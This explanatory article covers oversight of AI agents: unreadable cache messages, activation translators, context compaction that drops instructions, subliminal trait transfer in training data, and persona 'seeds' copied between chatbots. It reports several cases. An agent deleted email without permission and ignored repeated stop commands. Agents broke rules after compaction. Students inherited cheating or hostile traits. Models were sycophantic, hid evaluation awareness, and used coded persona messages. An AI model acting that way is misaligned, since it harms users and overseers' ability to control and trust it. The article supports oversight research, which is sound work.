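Nobody can read a cache, but anyone who runs the agents can replace it and see what changes. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) used this method on all three designs to test whether the gains came from the content of the messages, or whether receiving any well-formed cache would help the second agent.

They compared the following caches, all of the same size:

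- True: the cache that the sender produced for this question.
- Mismatched: a genuine cache that the sender produced for a different question.
- Zeroed: a cache with every number set to zero.
- Random: random numbers with the same average and spread as the true cache.
- Irrelevant: a cache from a sender that read material in the right format but without the answer.

The mismatched cache is the most informative control. The receiver gets the same set of caches across a batch of questions, but each cache is attached to the wrong question. Only the pairing changes, so any drop in accuracy must come from it.

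In the first experiment, the receiver couldn't answer without the message. The sender saw a list of four invented facts, each pairing two meaningless seven-letter strings, and the receiver had to say which of four strings was paired with a given one. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The table shows the average over three runs of 500 questions, with Qwen3-8B as the receiver.

| Design | True | Mismatched | Irrelevant | Zeroed |
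|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% | 24% | 2% |
| KVComm | 32% | 23% | 24% | 24% |
| C2C | 23% | 23% | 21% | 6% |

LatentMAS transmits content. The true cache gave a perfect score in every run, and the irrelevant one gave 23 to 25 per cent. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern with four other models, although Mistral-Nemo-12B reached only 84 to 86 per cent with the true cache. The pattern also held when they replaced the list of strings with short paragraphs of prose.

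With a mismatched cache, the score fell well below chance because the receiver used the wrong list. About 64 per cent of its answers were correct for the question the cache came from. In the payment example, a mix-up between two caches could send money to the wrong supplier, and there would be no readable message in which someone might have spotted the mistake.

KVComm transmitted about a tenth as much content by this measure. Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of the private facts through C2C, but they say this doesn't refute C2C's reported gains. Fu and colleagues trained the converter with both models reading the same text, so it never had to carry facts that the receiver lacked.

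### When the right message makes no difference

Cheng and colleagues then tested LatentMAS on ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver sees the whole question and could solve it alone. They used GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (school science) and MedQA. With Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the receiver scored 93.68 per cent whether it received the true cache or the mismatched one.

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, so they also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a set margin in either direction. They fixed the margin in advance at 2.8 points, to match the gain that Zou and colleagues claim over text. True and mismatched caches were equivalent within that margin in all seven combinations of a Qwen3 model and a benchmark. In one of the seven, Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the true cache had an advantage of 1.5 points. For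 Mistral-Nemo, they found no advantage for the true cache but couldn't establish equivalence. Random caches reduced the Qwen3 models' accuracy to almost zero, so the cache did affect the receiver's answers.

On MedQA, the Qwen3-8B receiver scored 75.2 per cent with the true cache, 74.8 per cent with the mismatched one and 60.5 per cent with the zeroed one. Nearly all of the benefit came from receiving some genuine cache, even one about another patient. A test that compared only the true and zeroed caches could have led someone to attribute the whole 14.7-point difference to the content of the messages. On ARC-Challenge, the true cache lowered Qwen3-4B's score to 88.3 per cent, from 95.8 per cent with zeros.

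Real tasks may fall between the two experiments, since agents often hold different documents. Brito and Baquero gave several agents separate pieces of the evidence for 65 questions. The agents answered 33.8 per cent exactly right when they passed on caches and 23.1 per cent when they exchanged text. The sample is small and the statistical support is modest, but the result fits the finding that caches matter most when the receiver lacks information.

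A smaller result may be the most useful one for overseers. When Cheng and colleagues also put the list of facts in the receiver's readable instructions, the receiver answered every question correctly, even with a mismatched cache. A company that relays caches could likewise supply the important facts, such as the approved bank details, in words. That should reduce the harm from an accidental mix-up, though the experiment doesn't show that it would help against a deliberately altered cache.

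### What a swap cannot reveal

The company could run a similar test on its two payment agents by swapping the caches for two invoices and seeing whether the payments change. If they do, the caches contain something that affects who gets paid. The company could also test for leaks by giving the first agent a password that the second shouldn't have, then asking the second agent for it. A correct answer would show that the cache had carried the password.

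A wrong answer would prove much less, because the cache might still contain the password in a form that a later question could bring out. The test can only detect content that affects the behaviour the experimenter measures.

Averages also hide rare cases. If a message helps with one question and hurts with another, the average stays the same, and an effect on one payment in ten thousand would not show up in a test with 500 questions. Cheng and colleagues also knew the correct answer to every question because they had written the lists or taken them from a benchmark. The company would have to build test invoices with known answers.

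Even then, the result only shows how the system uses caches in general. The employee reviewing tonight's cache still can't tell whether the first agent treated a forged invoice as genuine. She could rerun the payment with another cache, but if the outcome changed, she wouldn't know which outcome was right.

### Checking that nobody changed the message

Someone who alters a cache in transit may change what the receiving agent does, while any readable note sent with it still looks ordinary. Integrity marking addresses part of this risk. Brito and Baquero's version guarantees that a named sender handed over the cache together with that note in this session. *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) places a mark in the cache's numbers, so whoever runs the agents can confirm that the cache came from the expected sender and that nobody modified it in transit.

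Neither method establishes that the contents of the sender's cache are true or harmless. If the first payment agent has accepted a forged invoice, its cache will still pass the check.

### Translating activations into words

Some researchers try to make the numbers readable. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic developed the best-known recent method, the natural language autoencoder, and describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). It translates an activation, the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token, into text.

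The difficulty is judging a translation when nobody has the original in words. As Anthropic explains, nobody knows what an activation encodes, so there is no direct way to check whether an explanation is accurate. The method therefore checks whether the explanation contains enough information to rebuild the activation:

1. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives the activation h and writes a short text z.
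2. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only z and produces a list of numbers, AR(z).
3. Training adjusts both copies to make AR(z) as close as possible to h, by reducing the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖².

This procedure doesn't directly reward the text for being true or even understandable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that, in three Claude models, the explanations read as plausible interpretations and became more informative with training. For example, they revealed a user's gender or occupation when the model could have inferred it from the conversation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the explanations revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The team confirmed such findings with other methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model when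 they had access to the explanations.

According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the explanations also contain verifiably false claims about the text the model has read, and further training doesn't make such claims rarer. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the explanations could reveal when a model knew something it hadn't stated, had been misled by a hint, or was silently making something up. All their scores improved early in training, but some got worse when training continued. They reduced the number of false claims by changing the method, for example by letting it draw on several layers and tokens at once.

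A good reconstruction can still have serious omissions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version of the method that measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between h and AR(z), where 1 means that they point the same way. At a cosine of 0.95, the part of h that lies outside the reconstruction's direction is still 31 per cent as long as h, and the one fact that matters to an overseer could be in that part. The text may also be too short. Zou and colleagues estimate that it could take 377 tokens to match what a single latent step in Qwen3-8B can express. Their figure is a theoretical capacity, and the MedQA result suggests that agents may use little of it, but a couple of sentences can't completely record a step that contains much more information than they can hold.

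Another translator is the activation oracle, a fine-tuned copy of a model that answers questions about activations. An investigator could ask it whether the model represents an invoice as genuine. The Jacobian lens, also a translator, lists the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) presents, as an early result, an improved version of the lens that filters out spurious words and more reliably picks up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

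*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into research that could help safety work within about 18 months and less into fully explaining how models work. The team worries that models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The unreadable part of a model's work can therefore grow even if agents never exchange a cache. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy methods that monitor a model's activations directly.

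### When a translation counts as inspection

An official who reads a contract through a sworn interpreter has inspected it in the ordinary sense, because other people who know both languages can catch the interpreter's mistakes. Nobody can read activations directly, so trust in a tool that translates them has to come from tests where the experimenter knows what the model has read.

Cheng and colleagues' invented facts would suit such a test. The sender reads four facts that exist nowhere else, the translator works from the sender's internal state, and the experimenter counts how many facts the translation reports, omits and invents. The company could test whether translations help an approver by planting forged invoices and measuring how often she catches them, and how often she rejects genuine ones, with and without translations. If the translations made her better at telling forged invoices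 from genuine ones, she would be inspecting the messages in the sense that matters for oversight, at least for forged invoices and that pair of models. The results wouldn't cover problems the company hadn't planted.

For now, translations are more useful for finding things to investigate than for justifying approval. If a translation suggests that the first agent doubts an invoice, the employee can phone the supplier, and a false alarm takes her a few minutes. If it shows no doubts, the agent may have had none, or the translator may have missed them.

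Natural language autoencoders translate activations, but a cache holds the keys and values computed from them, so the company would have to record the activations while the first agent worked or find a translator built for caches. With a closed model, only the provider could do either. At 50 words per token, translating a single layer of the 1,000-token message would produce 50,000 words. The company could translate only the steps that have no text of their own, perhaps 40 of them, leaving the employee 2,000 words to read per invoice. Otherwise it would need another model to read the translations, and she would depend on that model's summary.

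It may be simpler for the first agent to send only a written note. According to Zou and colleagues' figures, using text instead of latent vectors lowers accuracy by about 2.8 per cent and takes four times as long. The note might still be wrong or leave out something the first agent had noticed, but the employee could read everything the second agent received from the first.

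## Compressed memories and what they leave out

After compaction, an agent depends on a note about its earlier work. The note can leave something out, and careful reading won't reveal the gap. Providers offer compaction in both human-readable and unreadable forms.

### Plain-text summaries and encrypted items

Anthropic's *Compaction* describes the readable form:

1. The API notices that the input has passed a threshold, by default 150,000 tokens.
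2. Claude writes a summary of the conversation.
3. The API returns the summary to the customer in a "compaction" block.
4. Claude continues from the summary. On later requests, the API drops every message before the block.

As of May 2026, the default prompt asked Claude to write down anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It didn't mention things the user had forbidden. Developers can replace this prompt with their own, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends doing so when the default summary drops something that a later turn needs. Developers will usually discover the omission only after the agent has needed the missing information.

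OpenAI's version follows much the same steps, with a threshold of 200,000 tokens in the sample code, but the customer receives an encrypted item, which OpenAI's *Compaction* calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The customer stores and returns this item like a block of encrypted reasoning. It carries forward the important parts of the conversation and the model's reasoning. OpenAI explains that it can also hold the definitions of tools that a developer added during the conversation, so it contains some of what determines the agent's abilities.

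*Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025) shows how readable summaries lose detail. In its example, an agent works through five customer-support tickets, and the software compacts the conversation twice. The first summary records that a customer's tracking number, 1Z856942470332, was reported invalid. The second mentions the complaint but not the number. Someone with only the second summary could guess that the agent once had a number, because the complaint is about one, but most omissions don't leave such a clue.

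### Why an omission is invisible

A reader can check each statement in a summary against files, bank records or the people involved. She can't find omissions this way, because different conversations can produce the same summary. Suppose two sessions are identical except that one contains an extra instruction, which compaction drops. Both may then produce the same summary, and a reader who has only that summary can't tell whether the instruction was given. She needs the original conversation or some independent knowledge of it, such as remembering that she gave the instruction.

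The payment agent can illustrate this. On the first morning, the employee writes: "If a supplier's bank details have changed, don't pay until I have phoned them." The agent pays 140 of 180 invoices and holds back three from suppliers with new bank details. At 200,000 tokens, the software compacts the session to 5,000. That turns about 150,000 words into 3,750, or ten hours of reading into fifteen minutes. The new summary includes these lines:

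- The agent has paid 140 of 180 invoices, and the total matches the bank statement.
- Three suppliers have sent new bank details, which are now in the supplier file.
- Next step: pay the remaining 40 invoices.

The instruction took up about 20 tokens, so keeping it would have used only 0.4 per cent of the summary. Without it, the three invoices that the agent was deliberately holding look like ordinary unfinished work. A colleague could check the payments and the bank details and find no mistake. The employee wrote the instruction, so she would probably notice it was missing if she read the summary. If the summary were encrypted, neither of them could notice the omission.

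### The deleted email

This seems to have happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. She had given OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, access to her email. According to her post, which Willison quotes, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting email anyway. A screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then telling it to stop three times in the next three minutes while it continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

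Yue blamed compaction. Fortune (2026) reports that the arrangement had worked for weeks in a test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction", she wrote. She knew the setup, so her account is good evidence that compaction removed the instruction. But it is her own diagnosis, and the posts Willison quotes don't include the summary the agent was working from.

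The missing instruction may not be the whole explanation. Another user suggested that the agent had separate instructions to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports Yue's reply that she had deleted all of those she could find but might have missed something, and that she hadn't worked this part out. The loss of the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after three later messages telling it to stop.

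Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. An agent reviewed an inbox under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Once the session exceeded 100,000 tokens, the researchers compacted it into a summary and sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted email in 30 of them afterwards. Only 25 of the summaries included the instruction. The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted it (37 per cent) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary included it (8 per cent).

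The 100 sessions combine 20 random seeds with five ways of asking the agent to continue, so they are less varied than 100 independent sessions would be. Compaction can distort a task as well as drop instructions. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam email.

### Whether the missing rule causes the harm

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tests whether agents break rules because of compaction or just because the conversation is long. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked for something that would break it. With the full conversation in view, no model broke a rule. After a single compaction, they did so in 30 per cent of episodes. One model, GLM-5.1, broke the rule 60 per cent of the time when Chen removed it from a summary, and never when Chen put it back.

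Compaction most increased violations of rules that a model wouldn't follow unless told to. For company rules such as a spending limit or an English-only policy, violations rose by 50 percentage points. For rules against things that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number, they rose by 6 points. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, broke rules more often after compaction (59 per cent) than when it had never been given them (37 per cent). With 27 episodes in each condition, this could be chance, but Chen's explanation that the summary presents the forbidden step as a normal part of the task fits the payment example.

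Chen compressed the conversations very heavily, so the 30 per cent figure isn't an estimate for everyday use. When Chen varied the summary length, 88 per cent of rules survived in 300-word summaries but only 23 per cent in 15-word ones.

### How often constraints disappear

Estimates of the loss differ widely. In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into conversations of about 100,000 tokens and found that the summaries retained 17 per cent of them on average. The test was hard, since one of their datasets joined about 128 conversations into each long one. But they also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software projects, and no method retained more than 28.6 per cent of those.

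Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found much smaller losses in 44 real sessions between users and Claude Code. Of 269 constraints, 81 per cent survived the next compaction. Their count includes descriptions of what to build, which the summaries rarely lost. Constraints on how the agent should behave did much worse:

| Kind of constraint | Share lost |
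|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, which it can do without a record of what it mustn't do. It can also recover a description of the product from its own files, but an instruction like "don't touch the billing code" may exist only in the conversation.

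Losses accumulate because each new summary builds on the last. In another experiment, agents had to recreate a program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on or wrapping the original. On average, summaries were missing 0.92 rules after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth, despite an explicit instruction in the prompt to keep constraints. Models differed greatly, with GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries missing 2.73 rules on average and Claude Opus 4.6's only 0.51, so newer models may lose less.

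Benchmark scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed when compaction happened more often, so a manager who only checked whether the work was getting done would see nothing wrong. The company's payment agent, for example, would still finish all 180 invoices. The experiment doesn't show that losing the rules made agents cheat, because the cheating that Salle and colleagues saw began before the first compaction.

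### Notes for later sessions and other agents

Compaction keeps one session going. For later sessions, many agents write memory files, ordinary text files that the software loads when a new session starts. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* explains that Claude Code's notes cover things like commands that worked, patterns in the project and mistakes to avoid. These notes survive compaction because the program reloads them from disk afterward.

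A user can read her agent's entire memory file, but Claude chooses what to save there, so her instruction may be missing. Claude Code also loads no more than the first 200 lines, so she could find her instruction on line 230 and wrongly conclude that the agent will receive it.

Agents also write notes for each other. A subagent in Claude Code starts without the main conversation or the main agent's memory file, although it may have a memory file of its own. The main agent writes its task, which in Anthropic's example is one sentence asking for research on session timeouts. The subagent in that example reads 6,100 tokens of files and sends back a 420-token result. The subagent misses any restriction the user typed into the main conversation if the main agent doesn't pass it on, and the main agent misses any warning in those files that the subagent doesn't report.

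Some software has an agent save notes just before compaction. OpenClaw (2026) can do this in a silent extra turn, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* describes a similar feature in its testing tool, Inspect, which warns the model before compaction. The notes can preserve important information that the summary omits. But a model that doesn't recognise an instruction as important may leave it out of both.

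### What each remedy lets a person verify

The four main remedies reveal different things, and most of them reveal less when the compacted memory is encrypted.

| Remedy | With a readable summary | With an encrypted item |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | Whether anything in it is missing from the summary | What went in, but not what came out |
| Pin instructions outside the compressed part | That the exact words are still in the context | The same, for the pinned words only |
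| Show differences | What disappeared or changed | Nothing about the item itself |
| Quiz the agent | Whether it can report a particular instruction | The same |

Keeping the original is the only way to find an omission that nobody anticipated. Few people will reread 150,000 words, but the employee could search her own messages for instructions and check the summary for each one. Developers can lose the original by accident. OpenAI suggests leaving everything before the latest compaction item out of requests to speed them up, and a developer who deletes those messages instead of storing them elsewhere would have no readable record.

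Giving an agent the full conversation along with the summary doesn't seem to help it much. Salle and colleagues saved the conversation to a file and told the agent where to find it. No model scored reliably better than with a summary alone, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The researchers measured how well agents completed tasks, so agents might still use such a file to recover rules that the summary left out.

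Pinning keeps an instruction out of the part that the software compresses. In Claude Code, a user can pin an instruction by putting it in the project's main instruction file, CLAUDE.md, which the program reloads after every compaction. Instructions tied to a particular folder, however, disappear after compaction until the agent next reads a matching file. Developers who use Anthropic's API can pause after compaction and add instructions back. In Chen's main experiment, pinning added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in all seven models.

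Someone first has to decide which sentences to pin. Wang and colleagues used a small model that read only the user's messages, and it preserved 90 to 95 per cent of the constraints. An agent can still disobey an instruction that remains in its context. When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction in the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions. Yan makes the same point about Yue's case, that an instruction in ordinary language is not an enforced boundary. If the email program itself had refused deletions without Yue's approval, her email would have been protected even if the agent forgot her instruction.

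Users can see the differences only if they can see the summary. Claude Code displays only "Conversation compacted", and OpenClaw by default displays nothing. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to programs such as code editors, would let users see a readable summary that "should faithfully represent the retained summary". If the retained summary were encrypted, the customer would have to trust the provider that the readable one matched it.

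An ordinary text comparison between 200,000 tokens and a 5,000-token summary would mark nearly everything as deleted. Comparing each summary with the next is more practical, and would have shown that Navid's tracking number was missing. Software could also list the user's instructions and mark each as present or missing, but it would have to determine whether a reworded instruction still meant the same thing. When Salle and colleagues used a different model for this check, their estimate of the overall loss rose from 19 to 24.5 per cent.

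A quiz is the only one of the four that gives a customer any information about the contents of an encrypted item. Wang and colleagues used questions with two possible answers, one of which followed the constraint. After compaction, models chose that answer about 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. When the researchers added the constraint back, models chose it at least 94 per cent of the time. A single correct answer is therefore weak evidence that an agent kept the constraint, because an agent that had lost it and was guessing would be right half the time. That agent would get five such questions in a row right about 3 per cent of the time.

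The wording of the question also matters, because asking "Should you phone the supplier first?" suggests the answer and puts the forgotten rule back into the conversation. The employee would do better to ask the agent, in a throwaway copy of the session, to list everything she has told it not to do. She would still need her own list to compare with the answer, and a correct answer wouldn't guarantee that the agent would follow the rule when the next invoice arrived.

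## Readable text whose effect on the next AI cannot be seen

An agent can disobey an instruction that is still in its context, as the inbox experiment showed. A person can read a text without knowing how it will affect the system that receives it, because the effect also depends on that system. The same text can change one model and leave another unchanged.

A person who reads a command like "pay invoice 212" can usually tell what it will make the next AI do. But someone can read training data from beginning to end without finding the trait it will give a model. The same may be true of the odd prompts and coded messages that some people copy from one chatbot to another.

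### Number lists that pass on a preference

Suppose the company wants a cheaper model for reading invoices and plans to train it on examples written by a larger one. The employee reads the examples and decides whether to approve them. She can catch wrong totals and stray personal data, but the examples may also pass on a trait of the larger model that doesn't appear in any of them.

Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with some trait writes data that has nothing to do with the trait, and a "student" model trained on the data acquires it. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment:

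1. They gave the teacher a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, which told it to love a particular animal.
2. The teacher continued lists of numbers, 30,000 times.
3. Software removed every answer that wasn't a properly formatted list, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a student on these lists, which means that they trained an existing model further. The student was the same model as the teacher, without the system prompt.
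5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal, and compared its answers with those of a control student. The control had trained on lists from the same model with no animal in its instructions.

One training example might ask for a continuation of "145, 267, 389" and give the answer "412, 533, 654", and a reader could understand all of it.

In the original study, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose owls 12 per cent of the time before training and over 60 per cent afterwards, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. Code and written-out reasoning passed on preferences too. Teachers trained to give harmful answers also passed on that tendency. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one student proposed eliminating humanity.

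The repetition reproduced the effect, but not consistently across traits and models. When the teacher's instructions favoured Donald Trump, Qwen2.5-7B students named him in about 78 per cent of their answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. But Qwen students trained on lists from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Ministral showed almost no effect for any trait.

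### Why the starting model matters

In the original study, OpenAI's models could influence each other, but they couldn't influence Alibaba's Qwen or be influenced by it. Cloud and colleagues proved a result, simplified below, that helps explain this.

Both models start from the same weights, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A small change to those weights, Δ, gives the teacher its trait. On any training input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by roughly JΔ, where J records how strongly each weight affects the output. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by εJᵀJΔ, where ε is a small positive number. The product of this change with Δ shows whether the student has moved towards the teacher:

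Δ · (εJᵀJΔ) = ε‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's first step never moves it away from the teacher's change, and moves it some way towards that change whenever the two outputs differ to begin with. For example, suppose there are two weights, Δ is (3, 1), and the output is the first weight minus the second. The outputs differ by 2, and the student's weights move in proportion to (2, −2). The second weight moves the wrong way, but the dot product with Δ is 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4, so overall the student moves towards the teacher.

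This argument depends on the shared starting point, not on the subject of the training data. The same Δ would have a different effect in a model with different weights.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the proof is best read as a local result about the first step of training, and real training takes many steps. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the effect lasts, using a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same weights and learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55 per cent of real digits on average, where guessing would get 10 per cent. The pull towards digit recognition was very weak,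 and on about a fifth of the steps it was absent or reversed. But when the researchers removed it from each step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, while the student copied the extra outputs as well as before.

In language models, the trait usually comes from a system prompt, with no change to the teacher's weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that a prompt such as "You love cats" works much like adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's activations, and that the student learns to add a similar list. Different models represent cats with different numbers, so the list has little effect on a student built from a different model. The finding also helps predict which traits will transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither adding the list directly nor training on numbers the teacher generated made the model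 name the animal.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether a teacher model passes on its preferences through meaningful associations. For example, a teacher that loves cats might write more nines because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared, which should have weakened the transfer if it depended on such associations. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. They propose that the teacher's preference changes its numbers through accidental connections, and that a student with the same connections can recover the preference from those numbers. If so, a person could not learn to spot the signal with practice, because it has no meaning outside that model.

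### More complex traits and fragile transfer

A preference for owls is harmless, and a one-line prompt can produce it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits closer to those an overseer would worry about. They trained one teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student, trained only on number lists, answered in French to 23.5 per cent of prompts with a female name and none with a male name. They pushed another teacher to cheat at chess, for instance by overwriting the board position. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the same model before training. Students trained on numbers from teachers without that push tried to cheat in at most 7.3 per cent of games.

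The researchers gave the chess students the teacher's probabilities for each next token as well as text. But another skill, counting letters, transferred through ordinary text. After a student trained on a letter-counting expert's answers to unrelated questions, its accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), traits also pass to a student model through the scores an AI judge gives its answers, so the judge doesn't need to write any training text. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students sometimes picked up a trait similar to the teacher's more strongly than the teacher's own, so testing only for the original trait could miss the change. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) extends the study of trait transfer beyond text.

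The best reason to doubt that this happens much by accident comes from Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's weights alone and trains a small add-on. In the open models they tested, the effect was strongest for add-ons of middling size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT then mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals. With no system prompt the figure was 13.0 per cent, not far above the 8.9 per cent before training. (OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody can say whether the original GPT results had the same cause.)

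But data can carry a teacher's trait even when transfer is fragile. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) studied two Llama models that picked up almost nothing under the usual method. The researchers could still recover the trait from the data, and both models acquired it after small changes to the training, such as adding sixteen random tokens to the system prompt. A dataset that had no effect last month could therefore have one after an engineer changes a setting.

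### Approving a training set by reading it

The employee with 10,000 examples would need about 28 hours to read them at ten seconds each, and the reading would not help her find hidden traits. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's number lists from the control lists. Shown one of each, it would pick the right one about 53 per cent of the time. Live Science reports that the original researchers also asked an AI judge to find the trait, and it failed. If the employee can't do better than chance, her approval is no evidence that the data is free of hidden traits. She should still read a sample for ordinary errors.

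Something close to this happens in normal work, even though invoices aren't random numbers and nobody at the company has planted a trait. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined the real training data of OLMo 3, an open model. At one stage, its developers trained it on about 260,000 pairs of answers, each with a "chosen" answer to imitate and a "rejected" one to avoid. The model dropped a correct answer under pressure from the user in 12 per cent of tests before this stage and 32 per cent after it.

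The researchers looked for examples that could have taught the model to give in to users. Only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model abandoning a right answer. The cause seems to be which model wrote each answer. In nearly half the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the chosen answer and a small one wrote the rejected answer, and the large model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on those pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the model learned to imitate the small model's answers, the rate was 0.6 per cent. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs made little difference.

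Nobody had filtered the data to remove traces of the trait, so this isn't subliminal learning in the strict sense. It is more worrying in one respect, because the teachers and the student came from different model families. Reading examples one at a time is the wrong test for this kind of fault, since every pair could deserve approval while the collection as a whole made the model worse.

The employee would learn more by asking which model wrote the examples, how that model behaves, and whether the student is a copy of it. Software can also search the data for a trait that she can't see. Hu and colleagues look for the system prompt that would make a dataset most probable. They first find a list of numbers that makes the dataset probable, then ask the model to put that list into words, and keep the sentences that best predict the data. When the datasets were number sequences written by teacher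 models that favored a particular animal, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. They tested only datasets built to pass on a trait, and the recovered text can contain inventions, such as material about carbohydrates in a prompt about flattery. As with translations of activations, she would learn more from a suspicious result than from a clean one.

### Persona prompts and memory packages

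Text can also change a model's behaviour without any training, simply by being in the conversation. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes people who copy such text between chatbots, often without understanding it. From April 2025, she found, many users of OpenAI's GPT-4o began to report that their chatbot had "awakened". The chatbot had taken on a named persona, typically with an interest in consciousness and a quasi-religious fascination with spirals. Many of these users then posted on its behalf. They carried three kinds of material:

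- "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on a later model, ChatGPT 5, and about half of them worked.
- "Spores" are packages of information about one particular persona, which a user can load into a new conversation or another company's model.
- Messages from one persona to another, which two users paste back and forth. Some consist of emoji and alchemical symbols, and one long exchange switched to a code called base64.

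One user quoted in CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026) joked, "We are being used as copy and paste bots." Lopez wrote that account too, so it adds details to her first one but doesn't independently confirm it. She reports there that users took up a project for the persona, such as a website or a campaign for AI rights, in about 30 per cent of cases.

Lopez found her cases by hand, going through hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts. By September 2025 she had recorded 115 and seen many more. She estimated the total at between about 2,000 and tens of thousands. The range is wide because nobody knows how many affected users post in public. One reader suggested that if affected users post as rarely as most people do, the total could exceed a million.

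Her evidence is enough to show that the practice exists, since anyone can look at the posts. It can't show how common the practice is, because she searched in places where such posts collect. She found few full transcripts, so she often had to judge from style whether a person or a chatbot had written something. About 30 per cent of the accounts looked new, and she couldn't tell whether their owners had others. Her judgement that most cases were harmful is based on what people posted, not on interviews with them.

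### Three explanations for the copying

Lopez compares the personas to parasites. A persona that leads its user to post seeds will appear in more conversations than one that doesn't, so such personas will become more common whether or not anything intends it. She thinks the pattern most likely emerged this way, though she takes seriously the possibility that some personas pursue their own aims.

A commenter on Lopez's post objected that her account leaves out what the users believe. A user who thinks a chatbot is a suffering mind, and posts its words to help it, is acting from sympathy. The commenter compared her account to describing Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replied that good motives don't prevent harm, and that many users were also responding to a flattering sense of their own importance. Both could be right, since sympathy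 might be what leads users to copy the seeds.

A third interpretation is that the personas mostly repeat human ideas back to people. Other commenters traced the imagery to internet horror fiction and older chatbot conversations, both probably in the training data. One suggested that a seed might carry almost no information and only trigger a tendency the model already has.

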